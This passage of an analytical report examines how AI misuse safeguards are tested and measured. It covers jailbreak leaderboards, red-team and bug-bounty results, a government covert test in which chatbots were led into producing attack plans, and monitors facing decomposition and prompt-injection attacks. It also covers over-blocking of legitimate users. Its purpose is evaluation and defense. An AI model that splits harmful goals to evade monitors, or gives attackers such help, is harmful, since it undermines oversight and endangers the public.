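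FAR.AI's publicity also overstates its results. The launch statement says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field, but the technical report counts any jailbreak that is universal in at least one field, and it found no universal jailbreak for biology on that model. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once", but GPT-5.6 Sol gave one harmful cyber answer in the test without jailbreaks, unless the automated graders made a mistake.

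The dollar figures cover the model provider's usage fees for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. The formula leaves out the cost of losing an account, so a provider that bans people quickly could make the same search much more expensive without improving its filters.

The leaderboard's biology results depend on the graders as well as the filters. FAR.AI's staff checked the automated graders against 600 answers they had labelled by hand. The graders wrongly counted 2.3 per cent of harmless answers as jailbreaks and missed 23.6 per cent of real jailbreaks, including 33 per cent of those in biology. If the misses were spread evenly across requests, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67 per cent and fail to qualify as universal. The misses can't be spread quite that evenly, since the same graders found ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok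 4.3. Even so, the counts of zero universal jailbreaks in biology are weaker evidence of strong filters than those in cyber, where the graders missed 11.4 per cent of jailbreaks.

Another likely reason for the biology zeros is that the providers filter biology more heavily. Without a jailbreak, Gemini 3.1 Pro's API rejected at least 97 per cent of biology requests before the model generated anything, but none of the cyber, explosives or radiological and nuclear requests. Grok 4.5's API rejected more than 80 per cent of biology requests and none in cyber or explosives. This pattern suggests that the providers' filters explain much of the biology result. They don't explain all of it, because GPT-5.6 Sol also resisted jailbreaks in chemistry, where its API rejected almost nothing in advance.

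In FAR.AI's mid-July test, Fable 5's API rejected every harmful request in all five fields. At the time, the filters also blocked most legitimate biologists, and Anthropic did not loosen the biology classifier until August. The leaderboard doesn't penalize blocking legitimate users, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

### What holding against a fixed set leaves open

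FAR.AI's random search satisfies the independence assumption better than most tests, because no combination depends on the result of an earlier one. Finding no successes in 1,000 random combinations puts the upper bound on the success rate at about 0.3 per cent. If the sample is representative of the whole collection of 100 million combinations, the result is compatible with up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks against Fable 5 made from these same public techniques.

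The $14,200 figure is a lower bound that comes from the same reasoning. When the search found no combination that worked, FAR.AI calculated the cost as if about three had. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same bound in biology, where the search found no way past either model's safeguards, so it can't be used to tell which model's safeguards are stronger. A larger search with no successes would raise the bound even if the safeguards stayed the same.

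FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, because running them on so many requests would have been too expensive. It notes that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The tests cover conversations rather than long tasks in which a model uses tools, so they miss much of what worries Anthropic about cyberattacks. FAR.AI therefore presents its Minimal Standard, which relies on the same techniques, as a minimum requirement, not proof that a model is secure.

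FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.8. But when Anthropic used an automated red-teamer that could respond to blocks, it completed 57 per cent of a set of short cyber tasks on Opus 4.8 and 5 per cent on Fable 5. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that the security vendor 0DIN found a similar gap, with 91 known jailbreaks working on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The tests used different tasks and definitions of success, so these results don't contradict the leaderboard. They suggest that two models can both score zero on a fixed set of attacks and still differ greatly in how hard their filters are to get past.

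### The red-teaming of Fable 5

Anthropic says in its system card that it expects its cyber classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top red-team experts, though not to be perfectly robust. To test them, it designed realistic offensive tasks that its earlier models could usually complete, so an attacker's failure was probably due to a block or refusal rather than the model's inability to do the task.

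| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two jailbreaks for single tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated red-teamer | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5 per cent of tasks completed |
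| AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single cyber requests; some steps of longer tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier approach; about five more on another method | One browser exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Fable 5's type of classifiers | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No success |
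| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |

The largest numbers in the card come from a public bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for the flaws they find. It tested Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to those on Fable 5. Because the two sets of safeguards used the same classifier but different probes, the results are good evidence about the classifier but weaker evidence about Fable 5 as a whole.

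The 1,000 hours is Anthropic's order-of-magnitude estimate. Spread over 100,000 attempts, it averages 36 seconds per attempt, so many attempts were probably quick variations on earlier ones. Two successes in 100,000 attempts is a rate of 0.002 per cent, but that rate can't be used to estimate the chances of an expert who spends a week on one idea.

Anthropic lists several other limits. Participants had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated red-teamer could, which makes it closer to a real attacker in this respect. The private bounty did target Fable 5 itself, but identity checks and a short schedule kept it small. Treating its 2,000 failed submissions as independent gives an upper bound of 0.15 per cent on the success rate per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000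 attempts would have a 78 per cent chance of getting through at least once.

SC Media quotes Anthropic as saying that the tasks behind the automated red-teamer's 5 per cent success rate were mostly simple, and that the company had seen no successful jailbreaks of its production system on more complex and realistic tasks. The simplicity makes the successes less alarming, but it also makes the low rate less informative about serious attacks. Trajectory Labs did complete a harder task, exploiting a flaw in Firefox, on Opus 4.8 with the same type of safeguards as Fable 5. The jailbreaks it found for several simpler tasks didn't work on other tasks.

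The AI Security Institute made the most progress against Fable 5's own safeguards. Within a few hours, its red-teamers developed a jailbreak that got answers to single requests in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task. When Fable 5 launched, they couldn't yet reliably get it to complete long tasks, but they were still modifying the attack and thought it might eventually do so.

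These results are interim, and the institute says the time it took does not measure the safeguards' relative robustness, because it was adapting its methods to long tasks for the first time. The results are consistent with Anthropic's expectation of several days, at least for whole tasks, though a few hours were enough for single answers.

The unnamed partner tested the same launch safeguards with 30 public jailbreaks and got no harmful answers to single requests. The institute got such answers within hours by developing its own jailbreak. A reader who saw only the partner's result would overestimate how well the safeguards block single harmful requests from a skilled team.

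### OpenAI, Google and the newer models

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests on its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once in eight attempts.

OpenAI presents this figure as evidence of improved refusal training in the model itself, with classifiers and later monitoring as further protection. The figure is weak evidence of how likely an attacker is to defeat the whole system. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59 per cent of OpenAI's jailbreak requests, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak when it attacked the complete hosted service. OpenAI's attacks may have been harder to resist, but the classifiers around the model probably account for part of the gap.

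According to its system card for Astra, OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing and used its latest automated attackers to look for new ones. Rerunning old jailbreaks checks that repairs still hold, but it has the same weakness as any fixed set of attacks. The automated attackers are closer to the one Anthropic used on Fable 5, but the two companies' results can't be compared directly, because OpenAI's 91.5 per cent is a rate of refused requests and Anthropic's 5 per cent is a rate of completed tasks. OpenAI says that Astra is safer with harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones.

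In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), which hosts Anthropic's bug bounty, launched a public tracker of safety tests. iAfrica reports that Google's newest models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, resisted prompt injection best, with attackers compromising them 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of the time within 15 attacks. Prompt injection targets an honest user's assistant, so these results don't show whether Gemini 4 is better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at stopping a user who is the attacker.

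Grok's resistance to jailbreaks may have changed. In August, the security company F5 (2026) ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last on its own leaderboard, which agrees with FAR.AI's results. A later edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third and Claude Fable 5.1 seventh. F5 uses a different scoring method from FAR.AI, so the new ranking doesn't show what a universal jailbreak on Grok 4.7 would cost, but it is a good reason not to apply the $58 figure to that model.

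Gray Swan's tracker also showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. A test that sends each request only once would miss this, however many requests it included.

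## Who runs the tests, and with what access

FAR.AI attacked four companies' models through their APIs, much as a paying customer could. The AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's launch safeguards with Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic has also let government red-teamers see its classifiers' scores during testing. A tester's access determines which safeguards the test covers and how much the tester can learn from a blocked request, so the same result can mean different things for testers with different access.

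An ordinary customer account puts a tester closest to an attacker's position. All the safeguards are active, including bans, and the tester gets the replies an attacker would get. But the tester often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model's own training or from a classifier unless the provider says so, as Anthropic does when a classifier is triggered in its apps. The tester may also never find out that the provider has flagged the account for review.

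If a provider exempts a tester's account from bans, the tester can spend days looking for weaknesses, including some that an attacker would probably not find before losing the account. Such a test can show how well the filters withstand attacks, but not whether the provider would have noticed the attacker.

### Testing with the safeguards switched off

Some testers work without the filters. The developer may turn off the classifiers and leave the model unchanged, or it may supply a helpful-only version that also lacks the usual refusals. Otherwise, testers who want to know what the model can do may first have to break its safeguards, as UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* acknowledges. (UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, which wrote this when it was still called the AI Safety Institute.)

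Suppose a tester sends the same 100 harmful requests to three versions of a model. The helpful-only version without classifiers gives useful answers to 80 of them, the ordinary model without classifiers to 30, and the complete hosted service to two. A tester with access only to the service would know that 98 requests failed, but not why. The results from the other two versions show that the model couldn't have helped with 20 of the requests, refusal training prevented another 50 harmful answers, and the classifiers stopped 28 of the remaining 30.

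A customer whose account has no classifiers could therefore get 30 useful answers, and a thief who stole the weights and trained away the refusals could get 80. The three runs don't show how well the classifiers work on their own, because the classifiers might have caught many of the 50 requests that the model refused. To find out, the tester would have to run the helpful-only version with the classifiers switched on.

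A newspaper would badly mislead its readers if it reported the figure of 80 as the service's failure rate, but a developer that published only the figure of two would leave out what an attacker could gain from a jailbreak. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that reporting only results with safeguards applied can make a system look less dangerous than it is.

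### Three levels of access

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't specify what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, each of which sets how deeply evaluators can access the model and how much information they get about it. They designed the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, which measure whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. Several of the methods would also be useful for testing safeguards, as the last column of this table shows.

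| Level | What the tester can do | What the tester knows about the safeguards | What a safeguard test would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send requests and read answers; use a helpful-only version; switch classifiers on and off | Which safeguards exist; known weaknesses | An estimate of how much protection the classifiers add |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see the classifiers' responses and some of the model's internal signals; train the model further | Blocking thresholds, error rates and the design of the filters | Which classifier stopped a request; how easily further training removes refusals |
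| AL3, white-box | Also inspect and change all the internal signals; test the classifiers separately from the model | The classifiers themselves and the data used to train refusals | Error rates on very large sets of requests; a more thorough search for weak points |

Black-box access in this scheme can include turning the classifiers off, which an ordinary customer can't do. A reader who learns only that a test was "black-box" therefore doesn't know whether the classifiers were on.

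Grey-box access would solve the main problem with an ordinary account, because the tester could see which classifier reacted to a request. If the classifier returns a score, the tester could also see how narrowly a harmful request got through. With white-box access, the tester could run the classifier alone on a huge set of requests without waiting for the main model to answer each one. The tester could then change the threshold and measure how many more harmful and harmless requests a wider safety margin would block.

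Deeper access makes weaknesses easier to find, so the meaning of a test result depends on the testers' access. If a team can see the classifiers' scores and still can't get past the classifiers, an outsider with the same skill and time will probably fail too. If the team succeeds, an outsider might still have failed, because the scores may have guided the attack. When testers use an ordinary account, a success proves that a customer could do the same, but a failure may only mean that they lacked information a luckier or more patient attacker would have found.

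Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for very large jumps or when the decision to release depends on the results. These rules don't work well for safeguards. When Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier in August, the public could get answers to many more biology questions, even though Fable 5 was no more capable. A change like that may need close testing even if the model is the same. The listed forms of model access also leave out bans and identity checks, so even a tester with white-box access could miss a provider's failure to remove attackers.

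Developers have reasons to limit access. A leaked list of classifier weaknesses would help attackers, and a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model for a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving testers accounts that expire, and recording what testers do with them.

### GAO's covert test of four chatbots

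The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested chatbots with the same access as an ordinary customer. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026 as GAO-27-108814, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. The developers didn't know about the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

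The investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a mass-casualty attack with explosives, and the other two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They began with free accounts and later paid for subscriptions on three platforms for higher usage limits. They planned to stop each test when the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

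The investigators first tried prompts they had prepared from published sources, and all four platforms refused. They then adapted their requests to each platform's replies and obtained information for an attack plan from every platform in under 12 hours. If they had stopped after the prepared prompts, they would have reported that all four platforms' safeguards held, which is consistent with the weakness of testing with a fixed set of attacks.

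GAO checked the chatbots' information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. It considered a plan viable if someone could probably carry it out using that information, whether or not the attack would succeed. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that GAO found the plans "largely viable" despite some factual errors, and that investigators didn't test every instruction.

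One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories on the day after testing, according to Brinsa, and GAO couldn't tell whether the deletions were safeguards or errors. Neither Brinsa nor IBTimes UK mentions any such action on the fourth platform. Its operator may have flagged the account internally, but a covert tester couldn't see that. The late suspension might have prevented further misuse from the same account, but the investigators still had the information they had already received.

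OpenAI graded each ChatGPT response separately and, according to Brinsa, found that only three of 325 (less than 1 per cent) fell short of its current policy. But an attacker may need only a few useful answers, and GAO instead judged what the investigators had obtained by the end of the test.

FedScoop reports that OpenAI also replayed the requests on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which refused the prompts behind all three responses. No outsider has verified this rerun. Even if accurate, it is weak evidence that Astra would have stopped the investigators, because they changed their requests whenever a platform refused.

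#### What the anonymous results can support

GAO labelled the platforms A to D. It withheld their names and the prompts because it feared that disclosure could help others repeat the experiments, according to IBTimes UK. Withholding the prompts is easy to justify. There is also a case for withholding the names, since attackers would learn from them which company had suspended an account and which had not. But without the names, customers can't choose the platform that responded best, and outsiders can't press a particular company to explain why it didn't act sooner.

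Naming the platforms wouldn't have let readers rank them, because each platform faced only one scenario, once. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO agreed it had run too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing platforms. Even if the four tests were a random sample of similar attempts, a true success rate as low as 47 per cent would be compatible with four successes (the rate p at which p⁴ = 0.05). The tests do prove that determined investigators could defeat each service's safeguards at least once.

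The results are also old. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the models as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. Fable 5 came out in June, after the tests, so the results can't show whether its classifiers work. All four companies told GAO that their products had since improved, but confirming this would require repeating the tests. An older model can also remain in use as the fallback for a newer one, as Opus 4.8 did for Fable 5.

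The type of account may also affect test results. According to FedScoop, SpaceXAI told GAO that it moderates accounts differently and that paid US accounts, like those in the test, have a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. A free account might therefore have met stricter safeguards, but an attacker could avoid them by buying a subscription if that were as easy as it was for the investigators.

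Anthropic objected that GAO had no baseline for measuring uplift, meaning how much more the chatbots helped the investigators than existing tools would have. The objection is fair. GAO's summary says the platforms produced plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months", but according to IBTimes UK, GAO told Anthropic that measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, according to MeriTalk, so it is unclear how much the chatbots contributed.

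The missing baseline weakens GAO's claim about danger more than its claim about safeguards, because the platforms gave a kind of help they had earlier refused, whether or not a search engine could have supplied the same information. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its letter that it couldn't verify the findings but didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content from an AI system.

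### The UK institute and CAISI

The two main government testers of advanced models, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), usually test models with the developer's cooperation rather than covertly. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce. Both have voluntary agreements with OpenAI, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that the collaborations have included security testing of the company's products and joint red-teaming of its safeguards against biological misuse.

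UK AISI describes itself as an independent check on companies' claims and a "constructive partner" that helps the companies improve. It thought the science was too immature for outside tests to certify a system as safe. It planned to start with automated tests that take a few days and move to more intensive work if the results were worrying. The most thorough tests of capabilities or safeguards, with full expert red-teaming, could take several weeks.

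CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user, shows why that extra time matters. CAISI got early access to the product and then attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws and at first thought that attackers couldn't exploit them. After further analysis, it combined them with another kind of attack and got past the product's protections about half the time, according to OpenAI. CAISI was testing whether an outsider could take over an honest user's session, so the success rate can't be applied to OpenAI's filters against malicious users.

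The public learned much less about CAISI's tests of Fable 5. When Anthropic announced at the end of June that it was restoring access to the model, it wrote that CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic didn't say how many attempts the researchers had made, how many hours they had spent, what access they had, or what they had managed to get from the model.

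The phrase "extraordinarily strong" is some evidence that a capable government team examined the safeguards and was impressed, because a company would take a serious risk by misquoting a government body in public. But a reader can't use it to compare Fable 5 with another model or to estimate how long an attacker would need. It also doesn't distinguish the safeguards that Amazon researchers got past from their replacements. No later result could clearly prove the phrase wrong, because nobody has said what "extraordinarily strong" safeguards should withstand.

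Anthropic also published UK AISI's results for Fable 5, in the system card, but these included approximate times, the kinds of request that succeeded, and a warning that the work was unfinished. CAISI may have found much the same and judged it impressive, or it may have found nothing.

Security concerns can justify withholding the prompts, but they don't explain why no figures were published. OpenAI published the success rate of CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent without explaining how to repeat it. For Fable 5, Anthropic or CAISI could have stated the version tested, the level of access, the hours spent and the most serious task completed. Until one of them does, it is safest to treat the verdict as a reason to ask for the results.

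### Who pays, who publishes and how long testers get

Governments fund GAO, UK AISI and CAISI, but a publicly funded tester can still depend on the company it tests. Anthropic has promised designated US government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, technical staff to work alongside the evaluators, and a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research. This should make better tests possible, since outsiders can't otherwise easily examine an unreleased model. But it also lets Anthropic influence the scale of the tests, and it gives evaluators who want early access to the next model a reason to avoid a public dispute over the current one.

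UK AISI lists the freedom to choose which risks to test as an advantage of independence. Testers can keep that freedom while accepting help from companies, but a report on a joint test should state who chose the tasks and who supplied the staff and equipment. GAO needed far less from the companies. Its investigators chose their own scenarios and used accounts open to any customer, but they could not see the classifiers or internal records.

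GAO also published its own findings alongside the companies' replies, so readers could see what each side disputed. For Fable 5, the public had to rely on Anthropic's account of the government testers' work. A developer's summary can be accurate and still omit the result an outsider would most want to see. Confidentiality terms can also restrict what outside researchers publish.

Government testers can also face pressure from their own government. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems in an exercise run with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI. They found 139 new ways past the systems' safeguards, but the finished report was never published. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* cites people familiar with the matter who told *WIRED* that officials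 withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the reason is unconfirmed. Public funding therefore doesn't guarantee publication, and testers need the right to release results even when their own government doesn't want them released.

Testers who work with developers before launch often have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that the EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They argue that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or repeat failed tests, and may find only obvious weaknesses. A short test of safeguards can also end before the testers have learned from their first blocked attempts. A report that gives the number of days but not the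 number of testers can still mislead, since two people working for 20 days put in fewer total working days than ten people working for a week.

Longer testing before launch also has a drawback, because the developer may change the model in the meantime and the evaluators may finish testing a version nobody will use. The developer could reduce this problem by telling them about each change and letting them repeat their most successful attacks on the final version. GAO tested products that were already on sale, but its audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, according to WFTV, and the public saw the results only in November. By then, each company could answer that GAO had tested an older product.

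## Testing monitoring, bans and identity checks

In GAO's covert test of four chatbots, one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. A count of blocked requests would not show that the provider was too slow to recognise a pattern and act on it. Monitoring, bans and identity checks are used to assess an account over time, so they need different measures from classifiers, which assess single requests.

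Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes misuse that these safeguards are meant to catch. In an operation that Anthropic reported in September, attackers targeted roughly 50 organisations. Their AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

This section uses Tern, the invented coding assistant, to illustrate five measures that suit these safeguards. The first is the share of misuse that the provider detects. Tern's developer can't calculate this from ordinary traffic because it doesn't know how much misuse it missed, so it asks testers to stage misuse through 50 accounts for 30 days. The monitoring system catches 40 of the accounts, or 80 per cent, though real attackers may behave differently from the testers.

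Time to detection is the time from an account's first harmful request to the first correct flag. Suppose the median for the 40 detected accounts is six days. The median for all 50 accounts would be longer, because it would include the ten that Tern never caught. A provider that reports only the median for detected accounts can appear faster by missing the most difficult cases.

The number of days before a ban is also a poor measure of damage. A ban on the second day is too late if the attacker got a working exploit on the first, but a ban after three weeks may be early enough if every attempt has failed. Testers should therefore count the usable harmful answers each account obtains, or the steps it completes, before the ban.

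The rate of return is the share of banned users who get back in under a new account. A provider that counts only the returning users it recognises will underestimate this rate, so the banned testers need to try to return and report whether they succeeded. If 30 of Tern's 40 banned testers return within a week, the bans kept only ten out for longer.

The rate of wrongful bans can be measured as a share of all bans or as a share of innocent customers, and the two figures can be very different. If Tern bans 1,000 real accounts and 100 of the bans are mistakes, 10 per cent of its bans are wrong. But if it has a million innocent customers, it has wrongly banned only 0.01 per cent of them. Counting successful appeals underestimates the number of mistakes, since some people will leave without appealing. Independent reviewers could instead examine a random sample of bans.

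A provider can easily improve one of these measures while making another worse. Banning every account at its first flag would reduce the harm done before a ban, but would also remove many innocent customers.

### Why most flags are false

When misuse is rare, most of a monitor's flags are false, just as most of a filter's blocks are. Suppose that 100 of 10 million requests are harmful, and that a monitor catches 99 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest. It would raise 99 correct flags and about 50,000 false ones, so only about 0.2 per cent of its flags would be correct.

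Reviewing every flag at two minutes each would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly ten months of full-time work for one person. A reviewer who read 200 flags a day would see a real one about every two and a half days, and might well dismiss it after hundreds of false alarms.

Catching the last harmful request would add only one correct flag. Cutting the false positive rate from 0.5 to 0.01 per cent would reduce false flags to about 1,000, so about 9 per cent of all flags would be correct. Lowering the false positive rate would therefore help human reviewers much more here than slightly raising the detection rate.

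A provider can also review accounts instead of single requests. Suppose the 10 million requests come equally from 100,000 accounts, and five of them each send 20 of the harmful requests. If false flags fall at random, an innocent account gets one flag per 200 requests on average. If the provider sends every account with at least five flags to a reviewer, the reviewer would see the five misused accounts and about 17 innocent ones, so nearly a quarter of the reviewed accounts would be misused.

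But false flags aren't spread evenly across users, because some people's legitimate work looks dangerous. If 200 of the accounts belong to security professionals and the monitor wrongly flags 10 per cent of their requests, nearly all 200 will reach the threshold. Only about 2 per cent of the selected accounts would be misused, and most of the innocent people under review would be security professionals. A provider that reports an average false positive rate should therefore also report the rate for these users.

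### What monitors catch, and when

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) tested whether monitors that read a whole conversation can recognise misuse in time. The benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In some, a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, which the paper calls a decomposition attack. In others, the harmful instruction comes from a prompt injection. The benchmark also includes harmless transcripts, attacks mixed with harmless requests, and copies in which the agent eventually refuses.

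The researchers took the starting material from earlier benchmarks. An open-weight model, Gemma 4, wrote the agent's replies and most of the simulated tool results. For each harmful transcript, the researchers defined a harm window, from when the agent first commits to something harmful to when it carries out the attacker's overall goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A first flag between those messages counts as timely, but one at message 71 is too late.

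The table gives results for four monitors that used Gemma 4 as the judge. The percentages are shares of harmful transcripts, with each monitor allowed to flag at most 10 per cent of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Decomposition attacks flagged | Flagged within the harm window | Injections flagged | Flagged within the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 78.4 | 33.4 | 81.5 | 62.4 |
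| The conversation so far | The combined intent of the tasks | 95.6 | 16.6 | Over the limit | Over the limit |
| The conversation so far | The agent's current action | 94.3 | 43.3 | 99.7 | 94.9 |
| Quotations selected from the conversation | The evidence in the quotations | 93.2 | 49.5 | 99.5 | 90.0 |

The second monitor caught the most decomposition attacks but couldn't separate injections from harmless work. Even at its strictest useful setting, it flagged 63 per cent of the harmless injection transcripts. The third monitor read the same conversation but judged the agent's action, and did well on both kinds of attack. A provider that tested monitors only on decomposition attacks could therefore choose one that fails on injections.

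The timing results look worse, mainly because the monitors flagged decomposition attacks before the harm window opened. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that many came at preparatory steps. One came before the transcript contained anything harmful. If a system stops the agent automatically, an early flag can interrupt work without enough evidence. But a provider that sends flags to reviewers may welcome the early warning, so the low scores don't necessarily mean the monitor would fail to prevent harm.

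Refusals raise a similar issue. When the agent refused at the point where it would first have done something harmful, most of the models still flagged 28 to 48 per cent of the transcripts. The benchmark counts these flags as errors because the agent did nothing wrong. But someone deciding whether to ban the user might want to know about a harmful request even if the agent refused it, especially if the user had made many such requests that week.

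The 10 per cent limit makes it possible to compare monitors, but it would allow more false flags than most review teams could handle. If the 10 million requests in the earlier example formed a million conversations, there could be nearly 100,000 false flags. The researchers warn against treating good overall scores as evidence that the monitors are ready for real traffic.

The alarm thresholds were also chosen using the test data. When they were chosen on separate data, the share of decomposition attacks flagged in time fell by about 12 percentage points on average. Language models labelled the message at which the harm window opened in those attacks. In a check of 40 transcripts, different models picked exactly the same message only 67.5 per cent of the time.

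The main results don't show how well the monitors would work against someone trying to evade them. The benchmark also uses single transcripts, so it can't measure whether a provider links several accounts, bans the right person or keeps that person out.

### When attackers can copy legitimate users

A longer history helps a monitor only if the attacker's history differs from a legitimate user's. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs*, a theoretical paper from July 2026, considers an attacker who sends the same request as a professional, claims the same purpose and answers any questions in the same way. The paper calls such evidence copyable.

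One of its examples is a request to analyse a software flaw. The request could come from an authorised assessor or an intruder. The model can refuse, advise on reducing the risk, explain the cause of the flaw or provide a complete exploit. The values below are invented to illustrate the argument.

| Answer | Value to the assessor | Value to the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Advice on reducing the risk | 0.4 | 0.1 |
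| Explanation of the cause | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Complete exploit | 1 | 0.95 |

Let u(a) be the value of answer a to the legitimate user and v(a) its value to the attacker. A safeguard may choose among the answers at random, giving each one a probability μ(a). If legitimate users must get an average value of at least q, the least help that attackers can get is:

Γ(q) = minimum of Σ μ(a)v(a), subject to Σ μ(a)u(a) ≥ q

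With these values, Γ(0.7) is 0.3. The safeguard can achieve this by always explaining the cause of the flaw, and no combination of the other answers does better.

An attacker who copies a legitimate user perfectly gives the safeguard the same evidence, so the safeguard gives both the same mix of answers. If that mix is worth at least q to the legitimate user, it must be worth at least Γ(q) to the attacker. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the attacker can copy the legitimate user's replies too.

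Splitting the work across sessions doesn't remove the floor either. If ten sessions each have a floor of 0.3, the attacker gets at least 3 in total, even if the safeguard has a record of everything that happened before.

The paper concludes that a provider can't offer useful capability, reliable safety and open access all at once. Reliable safety means keeping the help attackers get below the floor, and open access means that users of a hosted model don't need a hard-to-copy credential. A provider can keep any two by giving up the third, which means refusing everything, accepting the risk of helping attackers, or restricting the most useful answers to people with a trusted credential. Anthropic gives up some usefulness by blocking penetration testing on Fable 5, and it gives up open access with Mythos 5.

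#### How far the assumptions hold

The result holds only if every useful answer has some value to an attacker. This is plausible for a working exploit, but the value of help with installing a patch may be close to zero. The proof shows only that the minimum value is above zero. The paper cites evaluations in which legitimate professional tasks require harmful material, but it acknowledges that measuring the minimum would require assessing the possible answers for each kind of task.

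The attacker must also be able to copy the legitimate user, and there is good evidence that some can. The paper cites a real espionage campaign in which attackers falsely claimed to work for a legitimate security organisation, and a study in which attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12 defences tested. But that study shows only that attackers can defeat particular defences. It doesn't show that they can copy a professional's behaviour perfectly, and a novice may not know what a virologist would ask next.

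The result covers imperfect copying. If the closest imitation differs from legitimate behaviour by δ, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), the floor falls by at most δ. With a floor of 0.3 and a δ of 0.1, attackers could still get at least 0.2. With a δ of 0.4, the result no longer guarantees them anything. The paper doesn't estimate δ for any provider, so its title is stronger than its evidence about real services.

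The floor also describes the most capable attackers in the group, so a monitor that stops 90 per cent of less careful attackers may prevent a great deal of harm without lowering it. The calculation measures the help an answer gives rather than the damage that follows, so it leaves out the benefit of deterring people who fear prosecution. Despite these limits, a provider that relies on what users say about themselves should test its safeguards with people who lie well.

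### How much trusted access adds

A credential can lower the floor if legitimate users are more likely to have it than attackers are. The paper calls this difference d. For a yes-or-no credential, d is the gap between the two groups' chances of holding it. Suppose 60 per cent of legitimate assessors have a credential but only 5 per cent of intruders can get one, so d is 0.55. If the provider gives complete exploits to everyone with the credential and refuses everyone else, the average value is 0.6 for assessors and about 0.05 for intruders. Without the credential, providing the same value to assessors would give intruders at least 0.23.

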